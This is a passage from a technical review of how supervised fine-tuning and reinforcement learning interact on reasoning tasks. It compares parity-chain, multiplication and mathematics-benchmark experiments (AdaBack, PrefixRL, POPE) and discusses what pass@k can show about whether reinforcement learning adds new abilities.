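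The model learned the full solutions first, when its sampled accuracy jumped from 50% to about 55%, and the abridged ones later, when accuracy jumped to about 60%. After 5,000 supervised steps it had learned only the full solutions, and reinforcement learning from this checkpoint produced almost only full-length outputs. After 50,000 steps it had learned both, and reinforcement learning produced a mixture. Adding a length penalty from this later checkpoint gave an accurate model that wrote shorter solutions. The same penalty made training fail from the earlier checkpoint, because the model did not yet have a reliable shorter method.

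In its first 5,000 training steps, the transformer saw about 128,000 abridged solutions, each with seven steps of degree three, and this was not enough to learn them. The training set for the chain of parities had only 1,024 demonstrations, each with 15 such steps. The comparison is rough because this transformer started from scratch, saw each example once and had to learn several output forms together. Still, it suggests that degree-three steps can take far more demonstrations in practice than the roughly 2,200 in the earlier count, which left out constants. The experiment also shows that supervised training eventually learns such steps.

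### Multiplication

Parity needs little computation, so the researchers repeated the experiment with multiplication, which takes many steps that depend on earlier ones. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 808,000 problems with four-, five- or seven-digit numbers. The worked solutions contained the steps of the schoolbook method, and the other examples gave only the product.

When worked solutions were rare, greedy accuracy stayed near zero during supervised training. In some runs, sampled accuracy jumped to about p, which suggests the model had learned the worked form. GRPO then quickly raised greedy accuracy, to nearly 100% in some cases, and made the outputs longer.

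A guessed product of two five-digit numbers has about a one in 10¹⁰ chance of being right, so almost every output that passes the check is a worked solution. By the same calculation as for parity, a single round of selection would make worked solutions almost universal, even if they were a small share of outputs at the start.

The threshold for greedy decoding was close to 1/2 instead of 1/3. This is probably because the first token distinguishes worked solutions from short answers, so greedy decoding picks the more common form. In parity, both forms can begin with the same bit.

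Reinforcement learning again depended on what the model had learned before. With seven-digit numbers and p = 0.1, none of the three supervised runs learned the worked solutions, even after up to 38 hours on a GPU, and GRPO failed. A few early four-digit checkpoints only appeared to fail. They learned to multiply correctly during GRPO but did not learn to end their outputs, so the test counted their answers as wrong.

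### Why the chain of parities turned out differently

The table compares the chain-of-parities experiment of Amani and colleagues with the main run on mixed parity data, where d = 50 and p = 0.25. The figures for correct outputs and useful groups are estimates based on the assumption that the chain-of-parities model guesses every Z and the model in the main run has learned the worked solutions.

| | Chain of parities | Mixed parity data |
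|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | All contain every step | A quarter contain every step |
| Bits combined in a typical step | Three | Two |
| Number of demonstrations | 1,024, reused | Up to 12.8 million, including 3.2 million worked solutions |
| Model before supervised training | Pretrained Llama 3.2 1B | Small untrained transformer |
| Reward in the GRPO runs | Depends on every Z | Depends on the last bit |
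| Outputs that pass at the start of GRPO | 1 in 65,536 | 62.5% |
| Useful groups at the start | 0.01%, with eight rollouts | 83%, with four rollouts |
| Result of GRPO | Reward stays near 0.1 | Accuracy reaches 100% |

Worked solutions are a minority of the mixed data, but there are up to about 3,000 times as many of them as in the chain-of-parities training set, so the "few" in this section's title can be misleading. The steps in these solutions are also easier to learn. By the time GRPO starts, the model already carries out the correct procedure in about a quarter of its outputs. In terms of coverage, it needs about four samples to produce a full correct solution.

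On the mixed data, reinforcement learning also succeeded with the reward that checks every running parity, so the stricter reward in the chain of parities does not by itself explain the difference.

The two results are therefore compatible. With the mixed data, supervised training has already taught the model the correct procedure, and reinforcement learning makes the model use it routinely. With the chain of parities, supervised training on 1,024 demonstrations apparently did not teach the rule, so GRPO had almost no correct outputs to reinforce. The failed seven-digit multiplication runs resemble the chain of parities in this respect, even though their data were mixed.

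If this explanation is right, changing the amount of supervised data could reverse both results. GRPO should also succeed on the chain of parities, given enough demonstrations of it. It would probably fail after supervised training on a set of only 1,024 mixed examples, which would contain about 256 worked solutions at p = 0.25. A rough count of one example per visible bit suggests that about 100 worked solutions could be enough for steps of degree two, but the runs at p = 0.05 were unreliable even after about 256,000.

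## Tests on mathematics problems with pretrained language models

Supervised fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning failed on the chain of parities, while AdaBack succeeded. On mathematics problems, both methods usually work to some extent, and AdaBack often leads by only a few percentage points. Pretraining prepares a language model much better for mathematics than for hidden parities, although correct answers to hard mathematics problems can also be very rare.

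### AdaBack on school and competition problems

Amani and colleagues trained Llama 3 base models with about one billion and three billion parameters on GSM8k (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and DeepScaleR, the hardest of the three collections. They also made two variants of GSM8k. In one, all numbers and calculations are in base 7, so "10" means seven. In the other, each item combines two problems and their solutions.

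The table gives accuracy on test problems in percent.

| Problems and model | Reinforcement learning alone | SFT, then reinforcement learning | AdaBack alone | SFT, then AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1B | 6.8 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| DeepScaleR, 3B | 6.6 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| MATH, 1B | 6.4 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| MATH, 3B | 15.0 | 17.7 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| GSM8k, 1B | 7.9 | 36.7 | 39.2 | 43.2 |
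| GSM8k, 3B | 63.7 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| GSM8k in base 7, 1B | 4.8 | 14.4 | 18.4 | 24.5 |
| GSM8k in base 7, 3B | 4.9 | 45.4 | 43.9 | 49.9 |
| GSM8k in pairs, 1B | 0.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| GSM8k in pairs, 3B | 0.0 | 42.7 | 49.2 | 42.2 |

AdaBack alone beat SFT followed by reinforcement learning in nine of the ten comparisons, usually by less than three points. The exception was the 3B model in base 7, where AdaBack scored higher only when SFT came first. Each score is an average over the last five training checkpoints, not over repeated runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

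Reinforcement learning alone solved none of the paired problems, which resembles the failure on parity. The amount of reasoning is probably not the main cause. The same method brought the 3B model to 63.7% on single problems, and at that rate it would solve both halves of a pair about 41% of the time. But correct pairs are rarer than correct single answers at the start of training, and the pairs need an unusual output format, for which the researchers added a reward of 0.1. After SFT, which teaches this format directly, reinforcement learning reached 42.7% on pairs, not far below the 53% that its accuracy on single problems would predict.

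The two halves of a pair are also unrelated, so a mistake in the first does not carry over into the second, unlike in a chain of parities.

For the 3B model, SFT before AdaBack lowered accuracy on the pairs from 49.2% to 42.2%. Amani and colleagues suggest that SFT can narrow the model's search too early. The 1B model doesn't fit this explanation, because SFT raised its accuracy from 8.5% to 11.3%.

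### Where AdaBack did not help

AdaBack did not help the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on MATH, or either the base or instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8k. In these runs, rewards reached their final level early in training. The Llama model solved nearly all its training questions within a few hundred iterations. Amani and colleagues think these models had seen much of this material, or something like it, in pretraining. Prefixes make rewards more frequent, so they help little when rewards are already frequent.

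R3, which mixes prefixes of all lengths, did slightly better than AdaBack on GSM8k (41.5% against 39.2% for the 1B model and 74.2% against 73.3% for the 3B model). AdaBack did better on DeepScaleR (9.0% against 6.6% for the 1B model and 10.6% against 9.6% for the 3B model), but on MATH it led only with the 1B model. GSM8k solutions put each step on its own line, so R3 can cut them between steps, while AdaBack often cuts in the middle of one. The solutions also have only a few steps. R3's lead on such short solutions is consistent with the parity experiment, where adapting the prefix saved the most time on a chain of 16 steps.

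### Problems the starting model almost never solves

In the closest parallel to the parity task, Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama 3.1 8B had failed in all 512 attempts. Its pass@512 was therefore zero, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. The same model could solve every problem, but so rarely that they had to sample further to get one correct solution to each. They used the openings of these solutions as prefixes.

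After training with these prefixes, PrefixRL scored more than 45 percentage points higher than the strongest alternative on these training problems when tested without prefixes. The alternative was SFT on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning, with the same total compute, including the compute used to find the solutions. With Qwen3-4B the lead was 30 points. On AIME 2025, a competition outside the training data, PrefixRL improved accuracy by 12% over the same alternative. The researchers also report a rise from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025, presumably against a weaker comparison.

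Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) took the prefixes in *POPE* from human solutions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems, each of which it had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest prefix from which the model succeeded at least once, and then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without prefixes. Unlike AdaBack, their method keeps each problem's prefix fixed throughout training.

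The table shows their results in percent. The hard problems are the training problems themselves, without prefixes. HMMT is another competition, usually harder than AIME.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
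| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| SFT on prefixes with the model's own completions | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

The first row shows that repeated failure is weak evidence that the model cannot solve a problem. The model had failed 128 times on each of these problems, but about one attempt in 175 succeeded in a new test. A problem with that success rate has a 48% chance of producing 128 failures in a row.

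It also helps explain why ordinary reinforcement learning made progress here. At this success rate, about one in 22 groups of eight rollouts contains a correct answer, compared with one in 8,192 on the chain of parities. POPE's advantage was correspondingly modest, at two points with a single attempt and about ten with 16 attempts.

POPE's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning grew when the researchers added easy problems. With 1,000 of them, ordinary reinforcement learning solved 2.2% of the hard problems, while POPE still solved 14.0%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards. This can hold back progress on the rest because the model uses the same parameters for all problems. In a small experiment with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard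 one, while a closely related easy problem sped it up slightly.

This may be why Ran-Milo and colleagues found that easy problems helped. Their easy and hard problems all required the same procedure, as short and long chains of parities would.

### From finishing solutions to solving whole problems

Setlur and colleagues observed that back-generalization from problems with prefixes to the same problems without them happened gradually. Accuracy rose first near the prefix lengths used in training, then for shorter prefixes, and finally without any. Back-generalization took much longer when training used only very long prefixes, but it still produced a measurable gain after 800 steps.

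On one problem, the model initially used the Erdős–Gallai theorem in about 90% of its completions, and more than half of the prefixes mentioned this theorem. During training, the model used it less and less, while an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in under 2% of outputs, became more common both with and without prefixes. The model therefore did not simply learn to reproduce the prefixes. This evidence comes from a keyword search on a single problem, so it shows that such a change can happen but not how often it does.

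In another test, the researchers showed the model a hard problem with its full solution and trained it to solve a second, related problem. Its pass@4 rose to 63% on the second problem and to 60% on the first, even though the model never had to solve the first during training. Reinforcement learning on the second problem alone reached only 18%. The extra context brought no such benefit when the problems were unrelated.

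Qu and colleagues think this kind of transfer depends on the model revisiting earlier steps. A reasoning model often restates a problem or checks its work, so after a prefix it may practise steps the prefix already covered. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the prefix. It then did better on problems with prefixes and worse on the same problems without them, as their explanation predicts.

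On the chain of parities, the model cannot revisit a step in its output, so any transfer would have to come from the rule that the steps share.

### When demonstrations do harm

SFT on the chain of parities apparently taught the model too little, and on mathematics problems SFT can also make a good model worse. In experiments by Qu and colleagues, fine-tuning on full human solutions lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. Human solutions are short and polished, unlike the long exploratory reasoning that the model normally writes. Long fine-tuning made the model memorise the solutions and vary its outputs less, while stopping early left it unable to write reliably in either style. After reinforcement learning, the model solved barely more of the hard problems if it had first been trained with SFT than if it had not.

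Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, measured the effect of fine-tuning for too long. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a model whose pretraining data excluded the test problems, for either two or 32 passes over the same mathematics data. The model trained for 32 passes had slightly higher average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning (11.8% against 10.8%), but lower accuracy afterwards (17.5% against 20.0%).

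Reinforcement learning still added almost six points, so "fails" is too strong a word. But the over-trained model's next-token predictions had become much more concentrated, which left fewer alternatives to try. To repair the model, Liu and colleagues averaged its parameters with those of the base model and reset a small number of its units. This lowered its accuracy to 8.1%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 19.7%. Accuracy after SFT can thus be a poor guide to how well reinforcement learning will work.

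These results do not show that SFT is a bad preparation in general. Liu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Limozin and colleagues in which carefully controlled SFT followed by reinforcement learning remained a strong baseline. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a supervised stage also came before much of the training.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* gives an example where the two stages work well together. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8k data in which 5% of the examples contained a full solution and the rest had only the answer. Accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained only on full solutions. GRPO then quickly raised it to that model's level, even when it started after a single pass over the data, and the outputs grew longer. As on the mixed parity data, reinforcement learning made the model write out full solutions,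 which it had learned to do from a minority of examples.

Unlike on parity, the model kept improving after it caught up, and its later solutions no longer resembled those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest it was drawing on its pretraining. In similar runs on MATH with instruction-tuned Llama models, the checkpoints with the fewest full solutions gained the most from reinforcement learning. These models had probably trained heavily on MATH before their release, so the source of their gains is less clear.

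### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely. They compared models before and after training with outcome rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32B starting model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. They also found that the trained models' solutions were already reasonably probable under the starting models. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended what a model could solve.

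An average score can hide changes in which problems a model solves, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared results question by question in *The Invisible Leash*. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and up to 16,384 on some other tasks. They tested a 1.5B model trained with an extended form of GRPO on 3,404 questions in mathematics, logic, programming and other subjects. It solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On the mathematics questions alone, it gained nine and lost 62.

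Chance cannot easily explain this imbalance. When a question has a very low success rate, one model may solve it and the other fail just by luck, but if training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equally common.

A model may lose the ability to solve more problems as training continues. In the earlier version of *POPE*, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, the share of problems that a model failed in all 16 attempts first fell and then rose. After about 150 steps, the model could no longer solve some problems it had solved before training.

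Even so, Wu and colleagues report some large gains. On a graph-colouring task, the trained model was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every question. On three other tasks, including a harder version of graph colouring, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts.

Amani and colleagues present AdaBack as a counterexample to Yue and colleagues' argument. On GSM8k with the 1B model, AdaBack had a higher pass@k than ordinary reinforcement learning, especially for large k. This is good evidence that it found solutions ordinary reinforcement learning missed. But Yue and colleagues' argument concerns reinforcement learning without outside help, and they already accept that a model can learn new things from solutions it did not write. AdaBack receives correct solutions from the training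 set.

PrefixRL is a better test in this respect because its prefixes came from the starting model. On AIME 2025, its lead over the alternatives grew from 18 points at eight attempts to 28 at 64, whereas Yue and colleagues describe a lead that narrows with more attempts. However, 64 attempts are far fewer than the thousands that Wu and colleagues used, and the prefixes were taken from solutions found through a very large search. The starting model might still catch up with enough attempts.

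### What pass@k can and cannot show

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

Any success rate above zero brings pass@k close to 1 for large enough k. Language models normally give every possible output some probability, so in principle training cannot take a model from no chance of solving a problem to some chance. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on numbers of attempts that people could realistically make.

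The chain of parities shows how much depends on that number. The table gives the pass@1,024 of a model that follows the output format but guesses every Z.

| Chain length L | Correct by guessing | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 98% |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 22% |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% |

Suppose that training teaches this model the rule perfectly, so that its pass@1,024 becomes 100% at every length. Judged by pass@1,024, the model appears to gain almost no ability at L = 8 and almost all of its ability at L = 20, although it learned the same rule in both cases. A starting model that catches up at large k has sometimes produced correct answers, but it may lack the skill that makes the trained model reliable.

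Lucky answers are a particular problem in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time after 1,024 attempts, and almost always after 8,192. Wu and colleagues found that, with 8,192 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, a starting model answered 28 of the 30 problems correctly at least once (93.3%), compared with 25 (83.3%) for its trained version. Some trained models also concentrated on fewer final answers, which would reduce their lucky guesses as well as their sound solutions.

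Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems with success rates below 5%. On GSM8k, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six, excluding one unclear case for the starting model. Lucky guesses therefore don't account for most of the starting models' successes, but the AIME sample is very small. Yue and colleagues also found the same reversal in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

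Conversely, a model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. After n attempts with no success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts, 0.6% for 512 and 0.04% for 8,192. A model with a success rate of 0.04% on a problem has little practical use there, but reinforcement learning with enough rollouts could still produce a success to reward.

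Pass@k is most informative when two training methods start from the same model. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems with SFT and with a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but the SFT model solved more with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%). Whether the greater reliability from reinforcement learning or the wider range of solvable problems from SFT counts as better reasoning depends partly on whether anyone can check the answers, since extra attempts are useful only if someone or something can pick out the correct one.

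Frontier models now solve open mathematical problems, but their developers have not disclosed enough about training to show whether reinforcement learning created this ability or made an existing one more reliable.

### Combining known skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) takes a position between these two. It found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. If so, a trained model could solve problems that it could not solve in practice before, without learning any new elementary step.

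*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with this. The problems were chains of small calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, and each calculation used the previous result. Reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on problems with three to five parts when the SFT data included some two-part problems. It brought no improvement when the SFT data contained only single calculations, even though the model could do each calculation separately.

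The difference between the two studies may depend on how often the starting model combines skills correctly by chance. Reinforcement learning needs a few initial successes, and a handful of two-part demonstrations might supply them, as worked solutions do in the mixed parity data. Neither study establishes whether this explanation is correct.

In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two separate mathematics skills often gave more than 69% accuracy on each, but the trained models mostly failed on problems that needed both. They did better when the two skills were closely related. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on the separate skills helps less with combined tasks. It recommends training on multi-step problems rather than isolated exercises.

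### How far the comparison with parity goes

In hard mathematics problems, as in the chain of parities, later steps depend on earlier ones, the model rarely earns a reward for its final answer, and a correct opening makes success much more likely. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half the problems in DAPO-MATH-17K, a large training set, when Qu and colleagues gave it 32 attempts at each. The unsolved problems would usually contribute nothing to GRPO.

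However, the difficulty is spread differently across the steps in the two settings. Each revealed step in the chain of parities doubles a guessing model's chance of success. Setlur and colleagues found that accuracy on five hard mathematics problems stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key idea, then jumped. A model may be able to do almost every step of such a problem and lack only the right approach. In that case, revealing the approach helps more than working backwards one step at a time.

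Partly correct reasoning also helps more in mathematics than in parity tasks. If a reward depends only on a final parity bit, getting one step right barely changes the chance of success, so that step's task-advantage ratio is close to 1. In a mathematics problem, a useful lemma or a correct first equation can raise the chance considerably, and a model that makes a mistake can notice it and go back. The proofs that rewards carry almost no information about individual steps therefore don't apply to ordinary mathematics problems.

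Pretraining makes the largest difference. It gives the model some probability of writing a correct solution before SFT or reinforcement learning begins, and it teaches the model the rules of arithmetic and algebra, whereas the parity model had to discover its rule from 1,024 examples. This is probably why SFT followed by reinforcement learning works on GSM8k in base 7, where the notation is unfamiliar but the reasoning is not, and why AdaBack adds so little once a model already knows the material.

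### New inputs, longer chains and new rules

A model can generalise to new inputs that need a familiar procedure, to longer chains than it trained on, or to problems that need a rule it has not learned. Most of the experiments test only the first kind of generalisation. The table lists what each test required beyond the training data.

| Study | New inputs | Longer chains | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
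| Amani and colleagues | Yes, on parity and mathematics | No | No |
| *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* | Yes, on parity and mathematics | No | No |
| Setlur and colleagues | Yes, on other competitions | In part: from finishing solutions to writing whole ones | No |
| Qu and colleagues | Yes, on other competitions | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, including other subjects | No | No |
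| Yue and colleagues, Wu and colleagues | Yes | Not separately | Not separately |
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from difficulty 10 to 15 | No |
| *Select and Improve* | Yes | In part: from two parts in SFT to as many as five in reinforcement learning | No |
| *OMEGA* | Yes | Combinations of separate skills | Yes |

Amani and colleagues describe their two GSM8k variants as tests of generalisation to new symbols and longer reasoning. Both variants are unusual compared with pretraining data, but the models had already trained on base-7 problems and on pairs of problems before being tested on each. They therefore only had to solve new problems of a kind they had practised. A stricter test of longer reasoning would train models on single problems and pairs, then test them on three or four at once.

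Ran-Milo and colleagues had the clearest success with longer chains. Their model solved most problems that were harder than any it had trained on. But all of those problems used the same procedure, so the result might not hold when a longer problem also needs a new idea. *OMEGA* found that accuracy on problems requiring a new strategy was near zero in most settings after reinforcement learning, although the same training reliably improved performance on familiar kinds of problem.

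The parity task could test whether a model can learn new rules more cleanly than mathematics problems can, because pretraining is unlikely to have taught the model the answer. After a model has learned the chain with AdaBack, the experimenters could change which bits determine each Z and count how many examples it needs to learn the new rule. If it needed as many as an untrained model, learning the first rule would have taught it nothing about how to find another.
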